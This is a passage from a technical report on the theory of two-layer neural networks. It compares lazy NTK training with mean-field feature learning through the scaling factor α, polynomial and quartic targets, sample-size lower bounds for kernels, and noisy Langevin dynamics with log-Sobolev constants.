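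Later theorems replace the worst-case rate with one calculated for the specific problem, and some bound the error for polynomially long times or for all time.

### Multiplying the output by α

Now take the same network and multiply its output by α, so that f(x) = (α/m) Σ φ(x; θᵢ). Choose the clock on which predictions change at rate one, and let u be the residual f − y for a noiseless target. In the infinite-width limit, Mei and colleagues write training as two coupled equations:

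∂ₜρₜ = (1/α) ∇·(ρₜ ∇Ψ),

du/dt = −Hₜ u.

Here Hₜ is the tangent kernel of the current distribution ρₜ, averaged over the data. The factor α appears explicitly only in the first equation, where it sets how fast the neurons move. At α = 1 the kernel changes as fast as the predictions, while at α = 100 it changes by about 1% in the time the predictions take to change by order one.

For large α it is natural to freeze the kernel at H₀. Let u* be the residual that this would give, and let e = u − u* be the resulting error. Subtracting the two equations gives

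de/dt = −Hₜ e − (Hₜ − H₀) u*.

The first term cannot increase e, because a kernel has no negative eigenvalues. In the second term, the kernel has moved by about t/α, so the error grows at a rate of at most about t/α and is at most about t²/(2α) after time t.

Unlike the earlier bound, this one has no exponential factor, because the argument compares predictions. An error in the predictions does not amplify itself the way a gap between neurons can.

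The published bound has this form with an additional factor of D^(3/2), so it depends on the dimension. With d = 100, this factor is about 1,000, and an error of 0.1 at t = 10 would need α to be about a million, ignoring other constants. NTK scaling has α = √m, so it reaches that value at 10¹² neurons. However, the theorem is about infinitely wide networks, where m goes to infinity before α does.

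Chizat and colleagues prove the same quadratic growth in time for any smooth model with squared loss. For other losses, the constants in their general bound grow exponentially with the time horizon. They show that the error stays of order 1/α for all time if the output starts at zero, the loss is strongly convex, and the kernel matrix on a finite training set has a positive smallest eigenvalue. Under these conditions the weights soon stop moving, as in the NTK proofs. This result does not apply to the expected loss on new examples, because over a continuous range of inputs the kernel has eigenvalues arbitrarily close to zero.

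### A fixed kernel with moving neurons

The usual NTK proofs rely on every neuron staying near its starting point. Neurons can't do this if training adds random noise at each step, because the noise eventually carries them far away. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, showed that the kernel can still stay nearly fixed.

An added penalty on large weights balances the noise. If the weights start with a suitable Gaussian distribution, the noise and penalty alone leave that distribution unchanged, even though each neuron's weights keep changing. Training on the data moves the distribution away from the Gaussian, but when α is large, a small change is enough to fit the labels. The kernel is an average over the distribution, so it hardly changes.

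The proof measures the change in the distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and shows that this divergence is of order 1/α². An inequality for Gaussian distributions then bounds the transport distance, which is the average distance the neurons would have to move to get from one distribution to the other. As long as this distance is small, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays above half its initial value. The proof ends with the same first-moment step as the proof by Du and colleagues.

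For smooth activations and all t ≥ 0, the training loss then falls exponentially to a floor of order 1/α², and each entry of the kernel matrix stays within order 1/α of its initial value, up to logarithms. This improves on the t²/α bound, which becomes useless for long training. But α must exceed (n/λ₀)^(3/2), leaving out constants, logarithms and the input dimension. For n = 10,000 and λ₀ = ¼, that threshold is 8 million, while the rough condition for noiseless training earlier in this report, n/(λ₀√d), gives only 4,000 for d = 100. The theorem also assumes infinite width, so it does not give the number of neurons a finite network would need.

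### The same width in both regimes

Changing α at a fixed width can move a network from one regime to the other. Chizat and colleagues showed this with a two-layer network of 50 ReLU neurons in 100 dimensions, trained on fresh examples to learn a target made of 3 neurons. The neurons started in pairs whose outputs cancelled, and only the size of the initial weights varied between runs. Doubling all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network multiplies its output by four, so larger initial weights act like a larger α. Training reached a low loss from small initial weights, but with large ones the network was lazy and got stuck at a much higher loss.

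In another experiment, wider networks became lazy and predicted poorly when the output was divided by √m, but the test error stayed close to zero as the width increased when the output was divided by m.

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) mapped the crossover in much more detail in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*. Their main experiments used networks with three hidden layers, trained on 10,000 images of clothes sorted into two classes. They varied the width and multiplied the output by an extra factor that ranged over 11 orders of magnitude. The networks already had NTK scaling, so the α of this section is √m times the extra factor.

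Networks of different widths crossed from one regime to the other at different values of the extra factor, but their rescaled test-error curves coincided when plotted against α. The curves for the relative change in the kernel also coincided. This change was of order one near α = 1 and fell like 1/α in the lazy regime. For α of about 1,000 or more, the test error matched that of a frozen kernel.

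For α well below 1, the kernel changed by far more than its original size, roughly as α^(−1.3), because the weights had to grow a lot to produce an output of order one. Geiger and colleagues explain these scalings heuristically, without proof, but the experiments suggest that α also controls the crossover in deeper networks.

If the extra factor stays fixed as the network gets wider, α, which equals √m times the factor, increases and the network eventually enters the lazy regime. Adding neurons without changing the regime requires reducing the factor in proportion to 1/√m.

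In the experiments, the variance of the trained network's output over random initialisations fell like 1/m in both regimes, as sampling error alone would suggest, although it rose sharply when α was below 10⁻⁴. Averaging 20 networks removed most of this variance, and the test error of the average was then almost independent of the width. The theorems do not cover these deeper networks, but the results are indirect evidence that networks can track their limit much more closely than the exponential in the mean-field bound guarantees.

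### Which regime predicts better

Experiments disagree on whether networks do better in the lazy regime or with feature learning. In tests by Geiger and colleagues on four image datasets with 10,000 training images, fully connected networks mostly did better in the lazy regime, with an exception on a version of the handwritten-digit data reduced to ten coordinates. A convolutional network did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In a follow-up study that they cite, the test error of a convolutional network trained on n handwritten digits fell like n^(−1/2) with feature learning and like n^(−1/3) in the lazy regime, so the advantage of feature learning grew with the amount of data.

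Chizat and colleagues found that a standard convolutional network reached 89.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a widened, linearised one reached 61.7%. Part of this gap comes from poor optimisation, because the linearised network reached only 61% on its training data. *Mean Field Theory and Tangent Kernel Theory of Neural Networks* (Mei, 2019) cites a fairer comparison by Arora and others, in which the best convolutional kernel had 23% error and a trained network with the same architecture had 19%.

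A single number like α may also be too crude to predict performance. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that feature learning varies in more ways than two regimes can capture, and proposes measuring how training untangles the classes in a network's internal representation.

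## Learning polynomial targets under both analyses

Polynomial targets allow a direct comparison of the two theories because the degree of the polynomial determines how many examples and neurons a fixed kernel needs. One can then check whether a network whose neurons move during training needs fewer.

### A quadratic target with fewer neurons than dimensions

*Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) derives the exact test error for quadratic targets. The inputs are standard Gaussians in d dimensions, the activation is z², and the target is xᵀBx minus its mean, where the symmetric matrix B has eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Data are unlimited, so any remaining error comes from the width m. When m and d grow together, the error depends only on the ratio s = m/d and the eigenvalues.

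A useful summary of the eigenvalues is

κ = (Σλᵢ)² / (d Σλᵢ²),

the share of B's squared size that a multiple of the identity matrix accounts for. It is 1 when all eigenvalues are equal and close to 0 when a few dominate. The table gives the error for s below 1, as a share of the target's variance. The last column takes m = d/2 and draws the eigenvalues from an exponential distribution, for which κ = ½.

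| What trains | Test error | At m = d/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weights only (random features) | 1 − κs/(1 + s) | 83% |
| Linearised network, incoming weights | (1 − s)²(1 − κ) + (1 − s)κ | 37.5% |
| Full network, incoming weights | share of Σλᵢ² outside the m largest eigenvalues | 3.3% |

The linearised network can represent all of the quadratic target's matrix B except the part that lies entirely within the d − m directions orthogonal to all the starting weights. At m = d/2, in a basis adapted to the starting weights, this part is a block containing a quarter of the matrix's entries and half of its diagonal. The identity component of B is on the diagonal, so the network misses half of that component and a quarter of the rest. When the identity component accounts for half of B (κ = ½), the network misses 25% + 12.5% = 37.5% in total.

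The full network computes xᵀ(Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ)x plus a constant, and the matrix Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ has rank at most m. The best choice of weights keeps the m largest eigenvalues of B and drops the others. In this example the larger half of the eigenvalues holds 96.7% of the sum of squares, so little is lost. Random features do worst, and their error stays above 1 − κ = 50% however large m/d is.

Ghorbani and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent finds the best full network in the limit of small steps and long training, because at every other flat point the loss curves downwards in some direction. They give no convergence rate. The proof applies to the finite network, without an infinite-width limit. In simulations with d = 450 and between 45 and 4,500 neurons, the errors agreed closely with the formulas.

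The advantage of moving neurons depends on some directions mattering more than others. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the linearised and full networks both have error 1 − s. The same paper studies a classification problem in which two Gaussian classes differ only in their covariance, with eigenvalues that differ by at most a factor of two. At m = d/2, its formulas give a squared error of about 0.62 for the linearised network and 0.54 for the best full network, where predicting zero gives 1. (For this problem the paper does not prove that training finds the best network.)

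Once m reaches d, the linearised network fits any quadratic exactly and the gap disappears, but it returns for targets of higher degree. A companion paper, *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019), shows that a linearised network with a width well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) can learn only the part of the target of degree ℓ + 1 or less, even with unlimited data. For example, a network with between d and d² neurons learns nothing about a purely cubic target. In the paper's simulations in 30 and 50 dimensions, the linearised network did no better on such a target than predicting zero. A network with incoming weights placed by hand along the coordinate axes did much better, so a good solution existed, but the simulations did not test whether gradient descent would find it.

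### Why a kernel needs so many examples

Even an infinitely wide network is limited by the number of training examples. If the inputs are uniform on a sphere, the infinite-width kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, because the initial weights have no preferred direction. Rotating all the data therefore leaves the kernel unchanged. This is true of any fully connected network with independent Gaussian initial weights, including deep ones.

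A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of n functions, one centred on each training input. The degree-k parts of these functions span at most n dimensions, while the space of all degree-k functions on the sphere has roughly d^k/k! dimensions. If the target depends on a single unknown direction, then averaged over all possible directions, an n-dimensional subspace captures only a fraction n/(d^k/k!) of the target's degree-k part. The subspace cannot be adapted to the target, because the training inputs determine it and they contain no information about the target's direction.

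In 100 dimensions there are about 4.4 million independent functions of degree 4. From 100,000 examples, a kernel method can capture at most 2.3% of the degree-4 part on average, with any rotation-invariant kernel and any choice of weights.

Ghorbani and colleagues prove a sharper version that holds for each fixed target. If n is well below d^(ℓ+1), the test error of any such kernel method is at least the squared size of the target's parts above degree ℓ. Kernel ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, reaches this error if n is also well above d^ℓ. The polynomial behaviour that Montanari and Zhong found for the linearised network therefore comes from the symmetry of the kernel, and a better kernel with the same symmetry would not remove it.

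Glasgow and colleagues point out that a sufficiently wide network under NTK scaling has the same limitation as the kernel, so the number of samples it needs grows as a power of d set by the target's degree. Adding neurons does not help, because it only brings the network closer to the kernel.

The contrast is greatest when the target is itself a single neuron, σ(w*·x). Ghorbani and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for suitable activations, gradient descent on one neuron learns this target from about d log d examples. If σ is not a polynomial, a kernel method still has positive error when the sample size is any fixed power of d.

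These results assume inputs spread evenly in every direction, which images are not. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that if the data lie close to a subspace, the dimension of that subspace may determine how well random features perform. The exponents would then overstate the kernel's disadvantage.

### A quartic target and a moving network

*Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues, 2023) proves a gap between gradient descent and the NTK for a wide network that must learn both the direction and the shape of the target. This is harder than training a single neuron that already has the right activation. The target is h(w*·x), where w* is an unknown unit vector and h is an unknown even polynomial of degree 4, and the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere.

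The network has mean-field scaling, with all outgoing weights fixed at 1/m. Its activation is also a quartic polynomial, generally different from h. The incoming weights start at random on the unit sphere, and projected gradient flow keeps them there. Training uses one fixed set of n examples.

At infinite width and with unlimited data, the neurons remain symmetric around the axis w*. Only their alignments p = w·w* matter, which turns a d-dimensional problem into a one-dimensional one. For large d the loss is approximately

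½σ₂²(E[p²] − γ₂)² + ½σ₄²(E[p⁴] − γ₄)²,

where the averages are over neurons, σ₂ and σ₄ are the sizes of the activation's degree-2 and degree-4 parts, and γ₂ and γ₄ are the target's corresponding coefficients divided by the activation's. Training has to give the alignments the right second and fourth moments.

At the start, a typical p is about 1/√d, so both moments are close to zero. While p is small it obeys

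dp/dt ≈ g(t) p, with g(t) = 2σ₂²(γ₂ − E[p²]).

Each alignment grows exponentially at a rate of about 2σ₂²γ₂, so it takes roughly ln d/(4σ₂²γ₂) to grow from 1/√d to order one. The loss hardly falls during this burn-in time.

The rest of training is short but harder to analyse. If all the neurons gathered at one value of p, they could get stuck with the loss still positive. The proof assumes that γ₄ is at least 1.1γ₂², so a good solution must have spread-out alignments, and then shows that the neurons stay spread out enough to keep moving. The total time to reach an error ε is at most of order

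log d/(σ₂²γ₂) + (log log d)²⁰ log(γ₂/ε)/(σ₂²εγ₂⁸).

For fixed ε and γ₂, the first term dominates when d is large enough. The unit of time, 1/σ₂², depends on how the inputs are scaled, and would be about d for a ReLU on inputs of length one.

The logarithm is unavoidable for a random start of this kind. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) notes that with a quadratic target along one direction, even gradient flow on unlimited data needs time of at least order log d to leave its starting region, which translates into about d log d examples when training uses each example only once.

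### Error that grows no faster than the signal

For a training time of order log d, the Grönwall bound on a finite network's drift is a power of d with an unknown and probably large exponent. If the exponent made the required sample size larger than d⁴, the network would have no proven advantage over a kernel.

Mahankali and colleagues replace the constant L with the actual growth rate at each moment. Let δ be the gap between a neuron and its ideal partner. During the burn-in, the equation for p is nearly linear, so a gap in p grows at the same rate as p itself, as in the parity problem. In the other directions the gap grows no faster. Up to small corrections,

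d‖δ‖/dt ≤ g(t)‖δ‖ + new error.

An early error therefore grows by a factor of at most exp(∫g dt), the same factor by which the alignments grow. Since p starts near 1/√d and cannot exceed 1, that factor is at most about √d. This bound avoids multiplying a worst-case rate by the training time. After the burn-in, the proof uses a cruder constant rate, but the remaining time is only a power of log log d, so the extra amplification is smaller than any power of d for large enough d.

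The exponents follow from this factor. In units of 1/σ₂² and without logarithms, finite width adds new error at a rate of about d/√m, and the finite training set adds it at a rate of about √(d/n). The proof's estimates for the training set hold only while the average gap is below 1/√d. After amplification by √d, this requires

√d × d/√m < 1/√d, or m > d⁴,

√d × √(d/n) < 1/√d, or n > d³.

The theorem requires n ≥ d^μ examples, for any fixed μ above 3, and m ≥ d^(2.5+μ/2) neurons, both up to logarithmic factors. With μ = 3.1, that is d^3.1 examples and d^4.05 neurons. Gradient descent with small enough steps has the same guarantee after a number of steps polynomial in d.

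The advantage over the kernel depends on the constant in the growth rate. If the gap grew at twice the rate of the signal, the amplification would be d instead of √d, and the same calculation would require d⁴ examples, which is no improvement on the kernel.

*Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK* (Li, Ma and Zhang, 2020) introduced the idea of comparing the error with the signal. Its target is a weighted sum of |wᵢ*·x| over d orthogonal directions, with weights of about 1/d. A ReLU network of polynomial width reaches a loss of slightly smaller order than 1/d, while any kernel method with polynomially many examples has a loss of order 1/d or above. The kernel error is substantial because the target's parts above degree 2 have a squared size of only about 1/d. However, Li and colleagues modify gradient descent by freezing any neuron that grows too large, which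 the later paper avoids.

### Fewer examples, but not fewer neurons

For the same quartic targets, Mahankali and colleagues prove that with n ≤ d⁴/(ln d)⁶ examples, any kernel method based on the angle between inputs misses three quarters of the degree-4 part with probability at least 1/2. Together, the two theorems show that when d is large, the network needs fewer examples (d^3.1) than the kernel (nearly d⁴).

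The theorems show much less at realistic values of d. For d = 100, d^3.1 is about 1.6 million examples, and the counting argument still doesn't rule out a kernel capturing up to 36% of the degree-4 part. The network's guaranteed error is also weak, because the finite-width theorem sets ε = 1/log log d. With γ₂ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the guaranteed error is lower than the error from predicting zero only if log log d exceeds 10, which requires d above 10^9,500. The result describes how the requirements grow with d, and it would be a mistake to use it to estimate sample sizes.

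The network probably needs fewer than d³ examples. Mahankali and colleagues leave open whether fewer would suffice, and cite a result in which a single neuron learns a comparable target from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) uses a different method and obtains a sample size of d^(k*/2+2) for a network trained in two stages on Gaussian inputs, where k* is the information exponent, the lowest degree present in the target. For a quartic with k* = 2 this is d³, which matches the exponent of Mahankali and colleagues, compared with d⁴ for kernels. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) reports that for polynomial targets along one direction, efficient algorithms need no more examples than the statistical minimum, up to logarithmic factors.

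The mean-field result compares less favourably on width. Slightly more than d³ neurons are enough for a linearised network to represent any quartic, whereas the mean-field theorem requires d^4.05. The guarantee that a real network under NTK scaling stays close to its linearisation requires a larger width, n²/d for smooth activations, which would be d⁷ with d⁴ examples. But d^4.05 and d⁷ are sufficient widths from particular proofs, so they don't show which kind of training needs more neurons.

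The mean-field theorem also does not cover arbitrary labels. It requires a target that the network can represent, with γ₂ and γ₄ in a certain range. Flipping the sign of every label makes γ₂ negative, and this network can then no longer represent the target. A kernel method fits the flipped labels equally well, because its predictions change sign too.

The NTK guarantee for arbitrary labels therefore still holds, even though the kernel predicts poorly. Ghorbani and colleagues show that kernel ridge regression with a penalty close to zero fits even noisy training labels almost perfectly, while its test error stays at the level set by the higher-degree parts of the target that it misses. With 100,000 examples in 100 dimensions, a kernel can fit every training label of a quartic target and still learn almost nothing about the target's degree-4 part.

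## Adding noise to control the error at all times

The bounds given so far on the gap between a finite network and its mean-field limit grow with training time, so they become useless if training runs long enough. Adding random noise to gradient descent can keep the gap below a fixed level however long training lasts. The noise gradually reduces the influence of the neurons' past positions on their current ones, so old errors fade as new ones arise. However, training with noise can take exponential time. The gap can also stay bounded without noise if the loss falls fast enough.

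### Noise, weight decay and entropy

Mean-field Langevin dynamics is the infinite-width limit of a noisy form of gradient descent. In each step of size η, neuron i moves according to

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η(∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ) + 2τbθᵢ) + √(2τη) ξᵢ.

Here ∇Ψ is the usual mean-field gradient and ξᵢ is fresh Gaussian noise. The temperature τ sets the strength of the noise. The term 2τbθᵢ is weight decay. Without data, noise and decay would balance at a Gaussian distribution ν in which each weight has variance 1/(2b).

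As the width goes to infinity and the step size to zero, the distribution of neurons ρ follows a gradient flow on

G(ρ) = L(ρ) + τ KL(ρ ‖ ν),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term combines the weight penalty with an entropy term, which comes from the noise and favours spread-out distributions.

G has a single minimiser, ρ*, but ρ* generally does not minimise the loss. If some distribution has loss ℓ and divergence R from ν, then the loss of ρ* is at most ℓ + τR. With R = 10, a temperature of τ = 0.01 guarantees a loss of at most ℓ + 0.1. If the distributions with low loss are far from Gaussian, R is large, so the temperature must be low for the bound to guarantee a low loss.

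### The log-Sobolev inequality

Suppose that Ψ were frozen in its current form. The neurons would stop influencing one another, and each would settle into the distribution

π(θ) ∝ exp(−Ψ(θ)/τ − b|θ|²),

which favours places where Ψ is low. The log-Sobolev inequality controls how long this takes. It holds with constant S > 0 if

KL(ρ ‖ π) ≤ (1/2S) ∫ |∇ log(ρ/π)|² dρ for every smooth distribution ρ.

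The left side measures how far ρ is from equilibrium, and the integral measures how strongly the dynamics pushes it toward equilibrium. The inequality therefore rules out a distribution that is far from equilibrium but hardly moving.

The Gaussian ν satisfies the inequality with S = 2b. If π has two well-separated peaks of equal size, S is tiny. When all the neurons are in one peak, the divergence from π is about ln 2, but the ratio ρ/π is nearly constant wherever there are neurons, so almost nothing pushes them. They can reach the other peak only if a rare run of noise carries them across the low-density region between the two.

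Now let Ψ change with ρ again, and suppose that every π along the way satisfies the inequality with the same S. Then

dG/dt = −τ² ∫ |∇ log(ρ/π)|² dρ ≤ −2Sτ² KL(ρ ‖ π) ≤ −2Sτ (G(ρ) − G(ρ*)).

The first step uses the chain rule, the second uses the log-Sobolev inequality, and the third follows from the convexity of the loss in ρ. The gap to the optimum therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2Sτt). Nitanda (2024), in *Improved Particle Approximation Error for Mean Field Neural Networks*, credits this rate to two 2022 papers, one by Chizat and one by Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki.

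### Contraction against growth

*Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics* (Chen, Ren and Wang, 2022) proves that under these conditions a finite network stays close to its mean-field limit at all times. The proof uses one bound for early training and another for late training. In simplified form, the squared distance per neuron is at most e^(Lt)/m, as in the Grönwall argument. It is also at most e^(−ct) + 1/m, because the finite network and its limit approach nearly the same equilibrium at some rate c.

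The first bound is smaller until about t = ln m/(L + c), when both are about m^(−c/(L+c)), and the second is smaller afterwards. The distance therefore never exceeds roughly this value. For 10,000 neurons, it is 0.01 if c = L, but 0.43, a weak bound, if contraction is ten times slower than growth. The theorem itself gives only some positive power of 1/m, and its early bound has m^(−2/D) in place of 1/m when each neuron has D > 4 weights. *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for kinetic mean field Langevin dynamics* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to neurons with momentum.

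The dependence on m is better if one compares the finite network with the optimum ρ* instead of with the limit at the same moment. Let E be the finite network's objective per neuron minus G(ρ*). Applying the log-Sobolev inequality to one neuron at a time gives, in outline,

dE/dt ≤ −rE + C/m, so E(t) ≤ e^(−rt) E(0) + C/(rm),

where r is proportional to Sτ. In the Grönwall argument the error was a debt that collected interest. Here the network pays the debt off at rate r, and what remains is roughly the sampling error added over a time 1/r. Chen, Ren and Wang use a Gaussian example to show that the order 1/m is the best possible.

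Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda (2023), in *Convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, proved a similar bound for discrete steps. After k steps,

E ≤ e^(−Sτηk/2) E(0) + C₁(τη + η²)/(τS) + C₂τ/(Sm).

The second term is the error from the step size and the third is the error from finite width. Nitanda gives the width error of Chen, Ren and Wang in the same form, Cτ/(Sm). But in the explicit version by Chen, Ren and Wang, C contains a term proportional to 1/S, so for small S the width error grows like 1/S².

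Nitanda removed S from the width error altogether. The new bound is

E ≤ hQ/(2m) + a term that decays exponentially in time,

where h bounds the curvature of the loss (h = 1 for ½(f − y)²) and Q is the mean square of a neuron's output under ρ*.

If the loss were linear in the network's output, the neurons would not interact, and even a single neuron would follow the correct distribution. The error from finite width therefore comes entirely from the curvature of the loss. After long training, the distribution of the m neurons minimises the finite network's objective, so it does at least as well as m independent draws from ρ*. With such draws, the network's expected output on each input equals the output under ρ*, and the output's variance of at most Q/m raises the loss by at most hQ/(2m).

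For squared loss, Nitanda's identities also bound the function error. On the training inputs, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the finite network and of ρ* is at most 2E, which is Q/m after long training. This bound is as good as the one for independent draws and contains no factor that grows exponentially with training time.

### The price of a low temperature

The constant S still determines the running time. If the size of Ψ never exceeds B, the standard estimate is

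S ≥ b e^(−4B/τ).

It comes from a general result that a bounded change in the logarithm of a density can reduce S by at most an exponential factor. The ratio B/τ measures the height of the barriers relative to the strength of the noise.

The table uses the example values B = 1 and b = ½, which give each weight variance 1 under ν. It shows the time, 1/(2Sτ), in which the infinite network's gap to the optimum shrinks by a factor of e, and the width m at which the earlier error bound, τ/(Sm) without its constant, falls to 0.01.

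| Temperature τ | Estimate of S | Time | Width from the earlier bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 55 | 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.00017 | 6,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.2 | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

At τ = 0.5, a width of 300,000 is enough to control the error at all times. The Grönwall bound with L = 1 would already require that many neurons at T = 8, long before training converges. At τ = 0.1, the required time and width are both far too large to be practical, and the loss may still be well above its minimum because of the entropy term.

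With Q = 1, Nitanda's bound requires only 50 neurons at every temperature. But the running time in that theorem depends on the log-Sobolev constant of all m neurons jointly, and the general estimate for this constant is proportional to e^(−4mB/τ), where B now bounds the loss. For 50 neurons at τ = 0.1, the exponent is −2,000 and the estimated time is about 10⁸⁶⁹, which increases as neurons are added. Earlier papers on interacting particles had found constants that do not depend on m, but Chen, Ren and Wang point out that those papers assume weak interactions or a different kind of convexity from that of the loss in ρ.

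These times are upper bounds, and S can be far larger than the estimate if Ψ has no deep, separate valleys. If Ψ does have such valleys, noise takes a time exponential in their depth divided by τ to move neurons between them. Nitanda suggests that this dependence may be unavoidable for general non-convex problems.

The estimate also requires bounded neurons, so most of these papers fix the outgoing weights or clip each neuron's output. *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective* (Takakura and Suzuki, 2024) trains both layers by assuming that the outgoing weights adjust instantly whenever the incoming weights move. Its discretisation error is of order 1/m + η, but the running time is still exponential in the inverse of the regularisation strength, which also sets the temperature. *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks: Global Optimality with Linear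 Convergence Rates* (Zhang, Huang and Yu) trains both layers at the same speed with a specially chosen weight penalty, but its analysis covers only infinite width.

### Learning sparse parities

Suzuki, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics*, applied this theory to k-sparse parities. The input is a string of d random signs, and the label is the product of k of them. A kernel method needs about d^k examples. With noisy training, the classification error is at most about

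k² (log k)² d/n,

so k no longer appears in the exponent of d. For k = 2, the number of examples is proportional to d/ε, compared with d²/ε in the NTK regime. With more than about k⁶(log k)⁴d² examples, the trained network classifies every possible input correctly with high probability.

The width and the number of steps are both exponential in d. A distribution of neurons that computes the parity has a divergence from the Gaussian of order R = k(log k)²d, so the temperature τ has to be about 1/R or lower. Each neuron's output is at most k in absolute value, so B/τ is of order kR, which is proportional to d.

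Suzuki and colleagues try to limit the damage by annealing. Training starts at a high temperature and halves it in each round, starting from the previous round's solution. The slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than the loss itself, so Ψ shrinks as the loss falls. At every temperature the proof then has

S ≥ b e^(−8k(R+2)).

This estimate does not get worse as the temperature falls, which helps when the target loss is very small. It helps little with parities, because their final temperature is only about 1/R and the plain estimate has an exponent of the same order.

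The sufficient width is of order n² e^(16k(R+2)). The paper does not specify the constant in R. If it were 1, the exponential factor would be about 10^1,363 for k = 2 and d = 100. This width improves on Telgarsky's (128d)^(d/2) only for very large d.

Much narrower networks worked in experiments. Suzuki and colleagues trained networks of 2,000 neurons on two-bit parity, with d up to 150 and n up to 2,000 examples, for 10,000 steps at a temperature of 0.1/d. Accuracy began to rise above chance when n was roughly proportional to d, and was nearly perfect once n exceeded a multiple of d². Glasgow's proof for two-bit parity uses no added noise and requires a width of only a power of log d, so at least for k = 2, the exponential width comes from the method of proof rather than the problem itself.

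### Reducing the cost

Structure in the data can reduce the resources needed for training. Nitanda and colleagues, in *How Structured Data Guides Feature Learning*, study parities whose input coordinates vary in size. They show that fewer examples and a smaller width are enough when the largest coordinates determine the label. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2024), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, consider targets that depend on a few directions of the input. They define an effective dimension, which can be much smaller than d if the data are close to low-dimensional, and show that it controls the number of examples and the amount of computation needed.

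Tsipory and colleagues avoid the log-Sobolev constant. They draw the initial weights from the Gaussian distribution that noise and weight decay alone would leave unchanged, and prove that events that are rare enough at the start stay rare at all later times. In their setting, with inverse temperature β, an event with initial probability p has probability at most a constant times p^(1/(β+1)) at any later time. For β = 100, ignoring the constant, this bound guarantees a probability below 1% only for events that start with probability below 10⁻²⁰².

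Wide networks can meet this requirement because the probability of a badly conditioned kernel falls exponentially with the width. The width must therefore be at least βn/λ₁, up to logarithmic factors, where λ₁ is the kernel eigenvalue from the theorem described earlier. The loss then falls at a rate that does not depend on the temperature, until it reaches a floor that drops as β grows. Lowering the temperature tenfold requires about ten times the width, instead of an exponential increase in time. But the argument depends on a well-conditioned kernel, as NTK proofs do, and does not show that the network learns useful features.

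### Langevin training at any width

*Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets at Any Size* (Kumar, Jha and Mukherjee, 2025) covers networks of any width without comparing them with an infinite one. All the results above need a minimum width or make that comparison. The paper applies Langevin Monte Carlo, which is noisy gradient descent with a fixed step size and noise level, directly to all md incoming weights. The outgoing weights are fixed, with a total length A that does not depend on the width. The activation is smooth and bounded, such as tanh, and the inputs have length at most B₀. The labels are bounded but otherwise arbitrary.

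The main condition is that the weight penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² must be strong enough. For squared loss and tanh, the threshold is λ > 2A²B₀², whatever the width. Above it, the equilibrium distribution of the weights satisfies a Poincaré inequality,

Var(g) ≤ C_P E|∇g|² for every smooth function g.

This is weaker than a log-Sobolev inequality but still ensures convergence. Kumar and colleagues prove that the expected regularised loss on new data exceeds the lowest value possible at that width by at most

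C/n + (mdτ/2) × a logarithm + an error that longer training with smaller steps reduces,

where the temperature τ is defined so that the equilibrium distribution of the weights is proportional to exp(−regularised loss/τ).

The guarantee holds even for a single neuron, but only relative to what a network of that width can achieve. The second term also grows with the number of weights, md. For 1,000 neurons in 100 dimensions, keeping it below 0.01 requires a temperature of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ or less, even ignoring the logarithm. The running time and the constant C in the first term are both proportional to C_P, which the theorem does not bound. General bounds on C_P are exponential in md, and Kumar and colleagues call finding better ones a very challenging question. The theorem therefore removes the condition on width but does not show that training takes a reasonable time.

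The penalty is also strong. In the paper's regression experiment, the target is 2 sin(πx) for x between −½ and ½, with A = 2, so the threshold is λ = 2. At widths from 16 to 1,024, the training loss ended between 1.50 and 1.56. Predicting zero everywhere would give a mean squared error of 2 for evenly spread inputs. Replacing tanh with a straight line, which is accurate for small weights, and minimising the penalised loss by hand gives a mean squared error of 1.48, so the penalty alone can explain nearly all of the remaining error.

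Kumar and colleagues argue that the penalty does not dominate training, because the final loss changes with noise in the labels and convergence speed varies with width. But a heavily penalised network would show both effects, so neither rules out a heavy penalty. They also note that smaller outgoing weights lower the threshold. However, the incoming weights must then be larger to produce the same output, and in the linear approximation the two effects cancel exactly.

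## Single-index targets that take polynomial time

Without added noise, the tracking bounds described so far are useful only for short training times. In Mahankali and colleagues' setting, training takes time of order log d because the quartic targets contain a degree-2 part, which moves the neurons off the starting plateau quickly. If the target has no such part, leaving the plateau takes time that grows as a power of d, and the Grönwall bound then requires a width exponential in that time.

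Glasgow and colleagues proved that, for some of these targets, a network of polynomial width tracks the limit until the limit has learned the target. They know of only one earlier result showing that a network tracks the limit for polynomial time, and it concerns a special architecture and a symmetric target. The width in their theorem is far too large to use. The proof is more valuable, because it explains why errors grow much more slowly than the Grönwall bound allows.

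### A plateau of polynomial length

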